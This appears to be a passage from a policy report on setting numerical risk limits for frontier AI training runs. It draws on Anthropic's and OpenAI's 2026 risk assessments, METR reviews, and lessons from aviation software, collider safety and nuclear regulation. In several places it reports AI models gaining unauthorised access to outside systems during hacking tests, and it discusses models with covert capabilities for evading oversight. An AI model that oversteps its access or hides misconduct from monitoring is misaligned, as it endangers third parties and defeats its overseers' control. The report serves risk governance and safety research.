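Developers have not published estimates of this kind for their training runs. Anthropic's reports are among the most detailed public assessments of what a company's models might do, and they give their results in words rather than numbers.

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) rated the risk that the company's deployed models would act against their developers' intentions and contribute to a catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". In April 2026, after building a much more capable model, Mythos Preview, Anthropic rated the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". In August it raised the rating to "low". These ratings show that the risk rose at least twice, but not whether it doubled or grew a hundredfold.

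The August 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* makes its case about misalignment in eight numbered claims. Misalignment means, roughly, that a model acts in ways its developers would find unethical or clearly objectionable. Anthropic divides the risk by type of misalignment, according to whether it already knows of the problem and whether the problem appears in many situations or only a few. For each type, it treats the risk as the product of the probability that the problem occurs, the expected harm if it does, and the fraction of that harm that isn't prevented. This is the same method as the four-step chain, except that Anthropic describes the factors in words instead of giving numbers.

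According to Claim 3, for example, severe and widespread misalignment is "very unlikely" to have gone unnoticed. According to Claim 6, any catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. Mowshowitz reviews the report's definitions in detail and lists none that assigns a probability to such words. Other institutions have fixed scales, but the scales differ. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "very unlikely" for probabilities up to 10%, and American intelligence agencies use it for 5% to 20%.

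Whether a run passed would depend on the scale used to turn words into probabilities. If "very unlikely" means 10%, and "somewhat likely to be mitigated" means a 40% chance that nobody prevents the harm, the chance of unprevented harm is 4%. The run would then meet a limit of 1 in 200,000 only if the chance that unprevented harm killed a million people was below 1 in 8,000. If "very unlikely" meant 0.1%, which Anthropic's argument also allows, that chance could be as high as 1 in 80.

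Mowshowitz's sharpest objection is to Claim 6. He argues that if severe misalignment had spread through a model unnoticed, Anthropic's checks would already have failed, so it makes little sense to expect the same checks to limit the damage. In a risk model, this is the error of treating dependent steps as independent. Suppose unnoticed misalignment has a probability of 1%, and checks normally miss 10% of harmful actions. Multiplying the two gives 0.1%. But if misalignment had gone unnoticed, the checks might miss 80% of harmful actions, which would give 0.8%.

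Many of the other claims depend on Claim 1, that models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning an ability to get around the oversight Anthropic relies on. The absence of visible misconduct is reassuring only if the models could not have hidden misconduct. Anthropic acknowledges that several later claims would fail if Claim 1 did. The eight claims are therefore not independent, and an error in Claim 1 would weaken most of them.

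The August rating rose because of the incidents in hacking tests. The Next Web quotes Anthropic as writing that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", and that it chose "low" to allow for uncertainty. Senior staff disagreed about the change. Mowshowitz, who doubts several of the claims, also thought the uncertainty justified the higher rating. Uncertainty has this effect because averaging over the range of possible risks raises the estimate even if the best guess stays the same.

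### METR's reviews

METR has repeatedly agreed with Anthropic's ratings while finding the arguments for them inadequate. METR's May 2026 review of the February report considered the risk that a model could automate research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected that the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and one missing answer had been recorded as a "no". On that evidence alone, METR would probably have rejected the "very low" rating. It accepted the rating because of evidence that arrived after the model's release, including METR's own tests. An earlier METR review, from March, also gave weight to weeks of public use without a major incident. Evidence gathered after release comes too late to help decide whether a training run should go ahead.

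In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the August edition in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

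This was a fairly light review, based only on the internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto it. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. For a limit on runs, their reasoning matters more than their verdict. They relied on dangerous capability being low, which is the first number in the four-step chain. Each new run is likely to raise that number, and a safety case that depends on weak models stops holding when the models get stronger.

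METR had far more access for two documents it published in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe through automated research, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to The Next Web, Anthropic had said that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast.

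The other document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, shows how hard it is for outsiders to check such judgements. To avoid helping competitors, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

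Ajeya Cotra, who works with METR, wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as they can so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that the science of losing control of AI is too young for anyone to "verify" a company's safety claims, because the claims are too vague and there are no settled methods for measuring the danger. Anthropic fears that competitors would learn something from fuller disclosure, and they would. But a regulator that sets a numerical limit must be able to show why one run met it and another did not, which it cannot do with secret evidence.

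### A low risk now and a high one within ten years

In September 2026, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and warned that AI's developers sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the decade ends, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's Alignment Science team, publicly backed him. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported that Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within the next decade above 10%. The British radio station Gaydio reported that he also said "the risk from present models is low".

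These statements are consistent because they concern different models. Hubinger worries that AI systems will build smarter versions of themselves until the result is far more capable than people, and he thinks this is happening faster than expected. Suppose, using invented numbers, that such a system has a 40% chance of appearing within ten years and a 30% chance of killing everyone if it does. The chance of extinction is then 12%, even if every model that exists today is harmless.

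Other experts give very different figures. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, the median researcher put the chance of extinction or a similar loss of power at 5%, but between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording of the question, put it at 10% or more. In a 2022 forecasting tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record of predicting ordinary events, gave 0.38%. The two groups debated for months, but their estimates barely converged. Neither group has a record of predicting extinctions, so past accuracy cannot show which is right.

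Still, the disagreement matters little for the running example. If 1 in 100 of the covered disasters would kill everyone, the total limit allows a 1 in 100,000 chance of extinction over the decade. Even the superforecasters' 0.38%, spread evenly over the years to 2100, is about 1 in 2,000 per decade, or about 50 times what the limit allows. These forecasts include AI developers outside the limit, and the tournament predates today's models. But a government that believed any of the forecasts could not expect an average frontier run to pass.

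A 10% risk divided equally among 200 runs is about 1 in 1,900 for each, but few runs would carry the average risk. If Hubinger is right, nearly all the risk comes from the few runs that produce systems able to improve themselves. With the whole 10% concentrated in the last 20 runs, each of those would carry a risk of about 1 in 190, and the 180 before them might pass a limit of 1 in 200,000. Analysts would then have to recognise in advance that the 181st run was much riskier than those before it. Cotra doubts that anyone can confidently bound the risk even a few months ahead, because nobody knows whether self-improvement will suddenly produce much more powerful systems.

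## How far evidence can support a very small probability

In the running example, a run passes only if its risk is no more than 5 in a million. Aircraft engineers, particle physicists and nuclear regulators have all had to defend probabilities this small, and each group found that its evidence could not support as small a probability as it had hoped.

### Testing without a failure

Suppose a system comes through *n* independent trials without failing. If its true probability of failure in each trial is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which a clean record would be only 5% likely, and it works out at about

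p = 3/n.

After 60 trials with no failures, a tester can claim a failure probability below 1 in 20. To claim one below 5 in a million, the tester needs 600,000 trials with no failures, or about 950,000 with one failure. At 20 covered runs a year, 600,000 runs would take 30,000 years.

Testing is more useful for a single step in a risk model. If that step requires safeguards that fail less than 5% of the time, 60 test attacks without a success would support that figure, provided they resemble what real attackers would do. Sixty variations on the same request would provide little more evidence than one attempt.

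Engineers met this problem when airlines began to depend on software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a program that is allowed to fail only once in a billion ten-hour flights. A tester running one copy would wait over a million years, on average, to see the first failure. With 10,000 copies, the wait would still be 114 years.

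Fixing faults as they appear doesn't shorten the testing time enough. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli examined, a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% as programmers removed the first few bugs. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aircraft standard, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years because the remaining bugs rarely cause failures.

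Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that are used rarely but can be tested quickly. A program that handles one input a day, and takes a tenth of a second to do so, could meet the same standard after about 16 months of testing. A developer can test a filter on requests to an AI model in a somewhat similar way, by sending it millions of requests in a day. A training run can't be tested this quickly, since it may last months and any harm may come years later.

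Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* by asking what an observer should believe after watching a program run without failure. Someone who starts with no opinion and sees it work for 1,000 hours should give even odds that it will work for another 1,000. By the same reasoning, after a developer completes *n* training runs without a failure, this observer should put the chance that the next one fails at 1/(*n* + 2), which is 1 in 22 after 20 safe runs. An observer who starts out very confident of safety can remain so, but that confidence did not come from the tests.

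Other kinds of evidence help less than people expect. A mathematical proof that software meets its specification applies to a description of the software and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. A good development process makes faults less likely, but when Littlewood and Strigini wrote, nobody had the statistics to say by how much. They found that combining such evidence with testing supported stronger claims, but not strong enough for the most critical systems.

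Littlewood and Strigini stressed in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that their earlier work had not proposed a universal numerical limit. What evidence can show depends on the system, and Ashmore argued in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) that engineers can put a figure on software reliability in at least one meaningful case. By 2011, cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, so the main doubt had moved to whether the simulation was realistic and whether the program checking the answers was correct. That doubt is greater for frontier models, because they may recognise a test and behave differently in it.

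### The chance that the argument is wrong

Calculation can reach much smaller numbers than testing, because four modest probabilities multiply to a tiny one. But the answer holds only if the reasoning behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, separate the two possibilities:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed).

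Take a run whose risk model gives 4.5 in a million. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the model is badly wrong, and that the risk of disaster is 1 in 1,000 if so. The second term is then

0.01 × 0.001 = 10 in a million,

which is twice the limit by itself. The total is about 14.5 in a million. Better estimates of the four steps would not rescue the run, because even if they brought the first term down to zero, the 10 in a million would remain.

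A 1% chance of serious error is not a pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that leading journals apply, and many flawed papers go unnoticed. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in 1% to 2% of drug administrations, even though the arithmetic is simple and lives depend on it. Experts also leave things out. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics but overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium, and the bomb exploded with a yield of 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8.

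AI risk assessment has a much shorter record, but Anthropic had to correct the rating in its first Risk Report within six months because the report had overlooked the unfiltered contractor platforms. One such correction among a handful of public reports suggests an error rate well above 1%, though this correction changed the rating by only one step.

The 1 in 1,000 figure is harder to defend. Someone who thinks frontier models are basically harmless might put the risk at 1 in a million even if the risk model is wrong, so the possibility of error would add almost nothing. Someone who shares Hubinger's view of extinction already puts the average run at 1 in 1,900 or worse. The size of the correction therefore depends on what people already believed about AI, which is the disagreement the risk model was supposed to settle.

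An unknown error could also mean that the true risk is lower, but an estimate this small can be too low by far more than it can be too high.

Ord and colleagues reject the objection that this reasoning would forbid everything, even dropping a pencil. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world, but they reply that nobody knows of any way it could, so holding on to the pencil is just as likely to end it. People can, however, describe several ways that frontier models could cause a disaster. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny, in answer to a related worry that tiny probabilities of huge harms could paralyse every decision.

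### How physicists argued that colliders were safe

Physicists publicly disputed a very small probability around 2000, before the Brookhaven laboratory in New York began colliding heavy atomic nuclei. One fear was that the collisions might produce strangelets, hypothetical clumps of matter that could convert everything they touched, eventually including the whole Earth. Theory gave good reasons to think this impossible. Two groups also argued from observation that cosmic rays, fast particles from space, had been causing similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or making stars explode more often than they do.

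One group used the rate of exploding stars to calculate that the chance of catastrophe over the collider's ten years was below 2 in 100 million, and concluded that it would be safe to run for 500 million years. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, multiplied the bound by the world's six billion people and got 120 expected deaths. No government would approve a physics experiment that was certain to kill 120 people. The conclusion about 500 million years was also mistaken, because that period contains 50 million ten-year runs and a risk of 2 in 100 million per run would allow one destruction of the Earth on average.

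The other group had said that bounds as weak as about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". It withdrew such reassurances after Kent's criticism, but according to Kent, the American government had authorised the experiments partly on the basis of the original version.

Kent's figures are upper bounds rather than estimates. They give the largest risk the observations allow, and the true risk may be zero. Kent also left aside the theoretical arguments, which the second group considered sufficient. Kent's criticism is valid against people who offered the bounds alone as reassurance. It also gives regulators a sensible rule, which is to compare the bound itself with the limit when the evidence supplies only an upper bound.

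The bound could also be wrong. Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in the argument from exploding stars. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error is 0.3%, which is 150,000 times the bound. Theory can change too. According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), one physicist's early assurance that colliders could not make black holes rested on assumptions that advances in string theory later undermined.

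When the larger collider at CERN raised the black hole question again, physicists built a better argument. In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, Giddings and Mangano (2008) began with the standard prediction that microscopic black holes decay almost at once, then asked what would follow if it were wrong. Stable black holes made by cosmic rays would often carry an electric charge, so the Earth and the Sun would have stopped many of them. If such black holes were dangerous, the Earth and the Sun would no longer exist.

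Finally, they supposed that the black holes were stable and uncharged, so that they could pass through the Earth. Under some theories of gravity, such a black hole would grow too slowly to matter before the Sun died. Under the others, black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers know to be more than a billion years old. Where Giddings and Mangano were unsure, they assumed the worst, with the fastest possible growth in the Earth and the slowest in the stars. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) explains that the argument relies mainly on eight white dwarfs because the magnetic fields of neutron stars weaken the incoming cosmic rays.

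Layers of this kind reduce the chance that the whole argument fails. In the running example, suppose a second, independent safety argument has a 5% chance of being wrong. The chance that both arguments are wrong is then 0.05%, and the contribution from error falls from 10 in a million to 0.5 in a million. Adding the risk model's 4.5 in a million brings the total to 5 in a million, which is exactly the limit.

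AI developers can copy the layers of argument but not the strongest layer, because frontier training has no natural precedent going back billions of years. Their arguments also tend to share an assumption. Most of Anthropic's, for example, rely on the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* called for a separate team to play devil's advocate, an idea that transfers more easily to AI. Such a team could look for shared assumptions before a regulator treats two arguments as independent.

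### Mean, median or percentile

A run can meet the limit on best guesses and exceed it on averages, and the gap between the two grows quickly as analysts become less certain. Suppose their median for a run is 2 in a million, so that they think the true risk is equally likely to be above or below it. Suppose also that the range follows a lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve on a scale where equal steps multiply the risk by equal amounts. If they are 95% sure that the risk is no more than *k* times the median, then

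mean = median × e^(σ²/2), where σ = ln(k)/1.645.

The table gives the results in chances per million. The limit is 5.

| Statistic | 95th percentile is 10 times the median | 95th percentile is 100 times the median |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely value | 0.28 | 0.0008 |
| Median | 2 | 2 |
| Mean | 5.3 | 101 |
| 95th percentile | 20 | 200 |

With the wider range, the same run's estimated risk is thousands of times below the limit or 40 times above it, depending on the statistic used. The most likely value falls as the analysts become less certain. A developer that could choose the statistic could therefore show that almost any run is within the limit.

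American nuclear regulators use the mean. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016) explains that the mean gives decision-makers a single number that reflects the whole range, whereas the median is unaffected by how far the upper end extends. NRC staff considered adding a second test, such as the 90th percentile, but decided against it.

The mean is still the right figure to compare with the limit, but it depends on the part of the range that analysts know least about. In the right-hand column, about 88% of the mean comes from the worst 5% of possibilities. The result in the left-hand column also depends on a difference too small for any evidence about a frontier model to establish. If the analysts put the 95th percentile at 9 times the median instead of 10, the mean would fall to 4.9 in a million and the run would pass.

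A 95th percentile test requires 95% confidence that the run is within its limit. This is stricter in both columns, but it doesn't account for how far the run could exceed its limit in the remaining 5% of cases. If the 95th percentile were 1,000 times the median, the mean would be nearly seven times the 95th percentile.

Published uncertainty ranges are also likely to be too narrow. Ranges for reactors typically reflect uncertainty about a model's inputs, as Siu and colleagues acknowledge, and leave out errors in the model itself and accidents outside its scope. A regulator would have to add the chance of a flawed argument separately.

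### What reactor accidents say about calculated risks

Nuclear reactors offer one of the best checks on calculated risks, because analysts have been estimating the frequency of core damage since the 1970s. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, counted eight core-damage accidents at commercial reactors in about 15,200 reactor-years up to the end of 2012, or one per 1,900 reactor-years. Three of them were at Fukushima, and counting those as one lowers the rate to one in 2,500. The manufacturers of three newer designs calculated rates between 1 and 7 in 10 million, roughly 700 to 5,000 times lower than the observed rate of one in 1,900.

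Raju concludes that the accident record rules out such calculations, even if reactors have become steadily safer. This is too strong for the new designs, because the accidents happened at older ones. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) makes a fairer comparison by using the rate calculated for existing reactors, 1 in 10,000. That rate implied about one core-damage event in the history of nuclear power, but three to five had occurred.

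Analysts disagree about the count. Siu and colleagues report that published estimates of the accident rate range from about 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500 reactor-years, depending on which reactors and accidents each analyst includes. They object that a worldwide average treats very different plants as identical and ignores improvements made after each accident. American plants have had one such accident, at Three Mile Island, in about 3,840 reactor-years, which gives a 90% range for their true rate of 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1,250. Analysts' average estimate for American plants, about 1 in 20,000, is within that range, so the American record neither confirms nor refutes it.

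Researchers also disagree about whether old accidents should still count in estimates of current risk. Rose and Sweeting found one core melt per 3,704 reactor-years and little or no sign that the industry had learned from experience. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) found that the rate of accidents costing more than $20 million dropped significantly after Chernobyl. Both findings could be right, because costly accidents are much more common than core melts, so a trend in them is easier to detect.

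A calculated probability can be far too low if it wrongly assumes that failures are independent. At Fukushima, the tsunami disabled 12 of the site's 13 backup generators at once. Raju calculates that if each generator had a 1 in 10 chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others, twelve would fail together about once in 100 billion years.

An AI regulator would find such errors much harder to detect. If every run in the example carried a risk of 1 in 2,000, a hundred times the limit, there would still be a 90% chance that none of the 200 runs caused a disaster. The regulator could easily take a decade without a disaster as proof that the estimates were sound.

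Ord and colleagues suggest checking a risk model against smaller, more common events, and this would work for AI. Suppose a risk model predicted that AI models would gain unauthorised access to outside systems once in 10 million hacking tests. Anthropic's search, which found about one case in 47,000, would show the prediction was badly wrong. A correct prediction would be weaker evidence, because it would not show how often such an incident grows into a catastrophe.

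### Records that nobody survives to read

The historical record can also understate the risk of extinction, because only survivors can observe it. Suppose 500 of 1,000 inhabited planets suffer a catastrophe, and only 50 of those 500 still have inhabitants afterward. That leaves 550 inhabited planets, 50 of which have a catastrophe in their past. An estimate based on these planets would be 1 in 11, when the chance was really 1 in 2. If the catastrophe always killed everyone, no inhabited planet would have any record of one. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) sets out this bias in a simple model.

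Five years after the Brookhaven collider began running, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, found this flaw in earlier arguments that treated the Earth's long survival as evidence of safety. To avoid the bias, they used the ages of planets. If cosmic catastrophes were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early enough for observers to appear before a catastrophe struck. Because the Earth formed relatively late, they concluded with 99.9% confidence that such catastrophes happen less than once in a billion years.

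Nobody has a sample of other civilisations that built AI, so we can't make this correction for training runs. But the bias matters less for the running example's main limit. If 1 in 100 of the disasters it covers would kill everyone, the other 99 would leave people to record them, so a decade without one is real but weak evidence that such disasters are unlikely, and much weaker evidence that extinction is.

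### Claims that need less evidence

An argument that a model is unable to cause a harm does not require multiplying small probabilities. If the model cannot give useful help with a weapon, an attack with that weapon is no more likely when a filter fails or someone steals a copy of the model. METR relied mainly on this kind of argument when it accepted Anthropic's rating of low risk. The argument is less secure for AI than for physics, because Giddings and Mangano could use well-tested laws to limit how fast a black hole grows, while no known law limits what a trained model can do, and tests show only what testers managed to get the model to do.

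Simple physical barriers are easier to reason about than a model's behaviour. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* covers systems whose design lets an assessor calculate confidence with basic arithmetic. In one, a complex main system has a backup simple enough that it may have no faults. If the main system fails once in 1,000 uses and there is a 1 in 100 chance that the backup has a fault, both fail together at most once in 100,000 uses, provided those two events are independent. A data centre with no outgoing connection could serve as such a backup during training, but it would not prevent misuse after release.

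Conservative Bayesian methods can also reduce the testing needed. Assessors state only the beliefs they can defend, then assume the worst about everything else. Suppose an assessor is 99% sure that a safety method never leads to disaster. In the remaining 1%, the method might fail every time, so the first run carries a risk of up to 1%. After 200 safe runs, the worst case is a method that fails about once in 200 runs, and the risk of the next run is at most about 1 in 54,000. Showing that the risk is within the limit would take about 740 safe runs, compared with 200,000 for an assessor who started with no opinion.

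That is a large reduction, but 740 runs would still take 37 years at the pace in the running example, and the method would have to work equally well for every new generation of models. The assessor also needs a reason for being 99% sure, which is sometimes available in mature engineering fields but not yet in AI safety.

Evidence can support a comparison between two risks much better than an estimate of total risk. Two estimates from the same risk model share most of its errors, so Siu and colleagues consider the change in risk from altering a plant to be less sensitive to many uncertainties than the plant's total risk. If a second filter halves the chance that safeguards fail, it halves the risk from the biological pathway, whether that risk is 2 in a million or 2 in 10,000. The developer can therefore tell that the filter is worth having without knowing whether the run meets its limit.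 The comparison can still mislead if the filter creates a new route to harm that the risk model leaves out.

Analysis is also useful for finding weak points. A French study found that, under some conditions, core damage could be about as likely when a reactor was shut down or at low power as when it was at full power. The NRC then commissioned its own studies of two plants. Between the mid-1990s and 2016, the estimated chance of a core-damage accident somewhere in the United States fell from about 1 in 100 a year to 1 in 200, partly because of changes to the plants and partly because of better modelling. An AI developer can also use a risk model to find weak points. For example, asking how a group might get past a filter could lead the developer to check whether the filter runs on all of its traffic. The developer can fix a gap without knowing the probability of a million deaths.

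## Deciding whether a run may start or continue

A developer must decide whether to start a run even when analysts can't tell whether its risk is above or below 5 in a million. A regulator can apply the limit in two ways. It can compare each run's estimated risk with the limit directly. Or it can use the limit in advance to work out which abilities would be too dangerous without certain safeguards, and then judge each run by the model's abilities and safeguards.

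### Comparing the estimate with the limit

According to Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, companies in other industries usually apply a risk limit directly. They estimate the risk of an activity, and if the estimate is above the limit, they add safety measures and estimate again.

In the running example, the analysts' average estimate for the run is about 11 in a million. The chance that their risk model is badly wrong adds another 10, for a total of 21. The limit is 5 in a million, so the developer has to cut the risk by about three quarters before the run may start.

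The developer can choose how to stay within the risk limit, for example by adding a filter, tightening security or training a less capable model. A rule that required particular safeguards might lock them in before anyone knew which ones worked, and Koessler and colleagues list avoiding this as an advantage of a risk limit. Setting the limit in advance also makes it harder for a developer to look at its risk estimate and then decide that the risk is acceptable.

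The weakness of a risk limit is that it relies on estimates of AI risk, which Koessler and colleagues consider too unreliable to settle a decision alone. They also worry that a limit would encourage artificially low estimates. An analyst who halves two of the four probabilities in a pathway cuts its estimated risk to a quarter, and a regulator would struggle to prove either new probability wrong.

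### Working backwards to a capability threshold

On the indirect route, the regulator does the calculation before any particular run. Suppose it gives the biological pathway 2 of the run's 5 chances in a million and assumes that the model can give serious help with a weapon. In the risk model, a group that gets this help has a 0.02 chance of using it in an attack, and the attack has a 0.01 chance of killing a million people. The safeguards may therefore fail with a probability of at most

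(2/1,000,000) ÷ (0.02 × 0.01) = 0.01.

The regulator can now write a rule without using a tiny probability. If tests cannot rule out that a model would give a malicious group serious help, the developer must show that its safeguards prevent the group from getting that help at least 99 times in 100. About 300 realistic test attacks with no successes would support that figure with 95% confidence.

For now, Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies set risk thresholds, use them to inform but not determine their capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. They would give more weight to comparing risk estimates directly with the risk thresholds if those estimates became more reliable.

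The indirect route still leaves uncertainty, now in the 0.02 and the 0.01. If a second panel put both at 0.1, the safeguards could fail at most once in 5,000 attempts, and the developer would need to run about 15,000 test attacks without one succeeding. Under the original 99-in-100 rule, the pathway's risk would be 2 in a million on the first panel's figures and 100 in a million on the second's. The advantage is that the regulator chooses these figures once, in public, instead of leaving each developer to choose its own.

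A capability threshold is only as reliable as the risk calculation behind it, and developers seldom publish that calculation. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues found it unclear whether companies' capability thresholds kept risk at an acceptable level. If a company doesn't state a probability of harm, outsiders also can't tell how much more risk it would be accepting by relaxing a safeguard.

### What developers say they will tolerate

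The scoring in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* assumes a complete version of the indirect route. In that version, a developer should state the maximum risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity. It should then pair measurable signs of danger with required levels of protection, and use a risk model to explain why those pairs keep the risk within that limit.

None of the 12 developers met that standard in December 2025, as their low scores on risk tolerance show. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 39% for analysing and evaluating risk, compared with 75% for governance. One likely reason is that companies can borrow committees and audits from older industries but still have to develop much of the risk analysis.

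Developers promise to stop in some circumstances. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes conditions for halting development if safeguards are insufficient. Anthropic's 2025 policy, quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans*, called for the company to make a case that it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to "acceptable levels". If a company states no risk tolerance, it can wait until it has seen the model to decide what "insufficient" and "acceptable" mean.

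OpenAI came somewhat closer in May 2026 with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which says the company estimates the severity and probability of harm from weapons, hacking and loss of control. The framework does not set a numerical limit to compare those estimates with. Anthropic revised its own policy in February but still rates risk in words.

### The acceptance step in the EU's code

OpenAI wrote its framework partly to follow the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code treats accepting a risk as a separate step. A company divides each severe risk into measurable tiers, defined mainly by what a model can do, and includes a safety margin. It may use risk estimates to define the tiers but doesn't have to. It may go ahead only if it concludes that the remaining risk is acceptable.

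OpenAI has three tiers of hacking ability. A model in the highest tier can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Before deployment, OpenAI tests whether a model may have reached a new tier. Some tests can help rule this out, but a high score does not prove that the model has reached the tier, so staff also consider expert testing and outside evaluations. When OpenAI has been unable to rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, it has treated the model as having crossed it.

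The company then considers whether the safeguards are sufficient. It records why it finds the remaining risk acceptable and which foreseeable changes could undermine that conclusion. A regulator could use this record to see when the company ought to reconsider. But whether a model has crossed a threshold is "a holistic judgment", and two careful reviewers could reach different answers from the same evidence.

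The process also covers only models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, internal models, where the concern is that a model might get around oversight. A run can cause harm long before release, so a limit on training requires deciding whether the risk is acceptable before the run starts and at further points while it continues.

### What a safety case must contain

On either route, somebody has to connect the evidence to the decision. Safety engineers do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe in a given setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965. Industries from aerospace to healthcare now use them.

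A safety case starts with a claim that could turn out to be false. In the running example, the claim is that this run, with its listed safeguards, has at most a 5 in a million chance of causing a covered disaster. The developer then lists the hazards and makes a supporting claim about each one. For frontier AI, these claims usually take one of three forms: the model cannot cause the harm, the safeguards would prevent it, or the model is unlikely to attempt it. The last form doesn't address misuse, because in that case a person supplies the intention.

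Each claim needs evidence and an argument for why the evidence supports it. Three hundred failed attacks on a filter are weak evidence unless the developer can explain why they resemble real attacks and how it knows that all traffic passes through the filter. Feakins and colleagues found that one published framework for AI lacked this kind of argument and gave only evidence for a claim that a system posed no risk of novel cyberattacks.

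Their main criticism is that most work on AI safety cases covers the decision to release a finished model, so the model counts as safe because its developer tested it and found nothing wrong. In aerospace, engineers also have to show that they made safe choices throughout the design, and they keep the case up to date until the system is retired. Feakins and colleagues warn that a case written at the end can become "paper safety", a document that approves a decision already made.

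This objection is even stronger for a limit on training, because a case written afterwards cannot prevent a disaster during the run. The comparison with aerospace is limited, though, because an engineer chooses the shape of a turbine blade and can calculate the stresses on it, while nobody directly chooses what a neural network will be able to do. AI developers will therefore have to rely more on tests. But they choose the training data, the rewards and the barriers around the model, and they can defend those choices before the run starts.

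Feakins and colleagues also object to separate cases for separate stages, such as pre-training, because the stages affect one another. A regulator could instead require a single case that the developer updates before each new stage. That would suit the running example, in which one covered run includes everything the developer trains from it within twelve months.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl et al., 2024) suggests that governments consider using safety cases to assess compliance with future rules. If the rule is a risk limit, the safety case's main claim would have to include the numerical limit. Otherwise two developers could both argue persuasively that their runs were "acceptably safe" while accepting risks that differed by a factor of a hundred.

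### OpenAI's pauses and guidelines in 2026

On 7 August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* that OpenAI "cannot rule out" critical hacking abilities in its forthcoming model Astra and was pausing some work.

On 18 August OpenAI announced the two-week pause in reinforcement learning and the hold on its largest planned run. It cited the evidence about Astra and a July incident in which its models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during an internal test. Smaller runs and evaluations continued, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*.

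刘 (2026) reported in *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that OpenAI used the smaller runs to observe its models, check safeguards and gather evidence about alignment. OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, aiming to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. The company estimated that monitoring would add about 20% to the computation the monitored models used, a substantial increase that suggests the slowdown was more than symbolic.

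According to 刘, some observers still doubted OpenAI's explanation. They complained that outsiders could not check whether OpenAI had met its own conditions for resuming, and some suspected that a developer could use safety as an excuse when a run was going badly. The article gives no evidence that this happened, but outsiders could not rule it out.

On 28 September OpenAI published its guidelines on the safety documentation a frontier reinforcement learning run needs before it continues. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power will be difficult.

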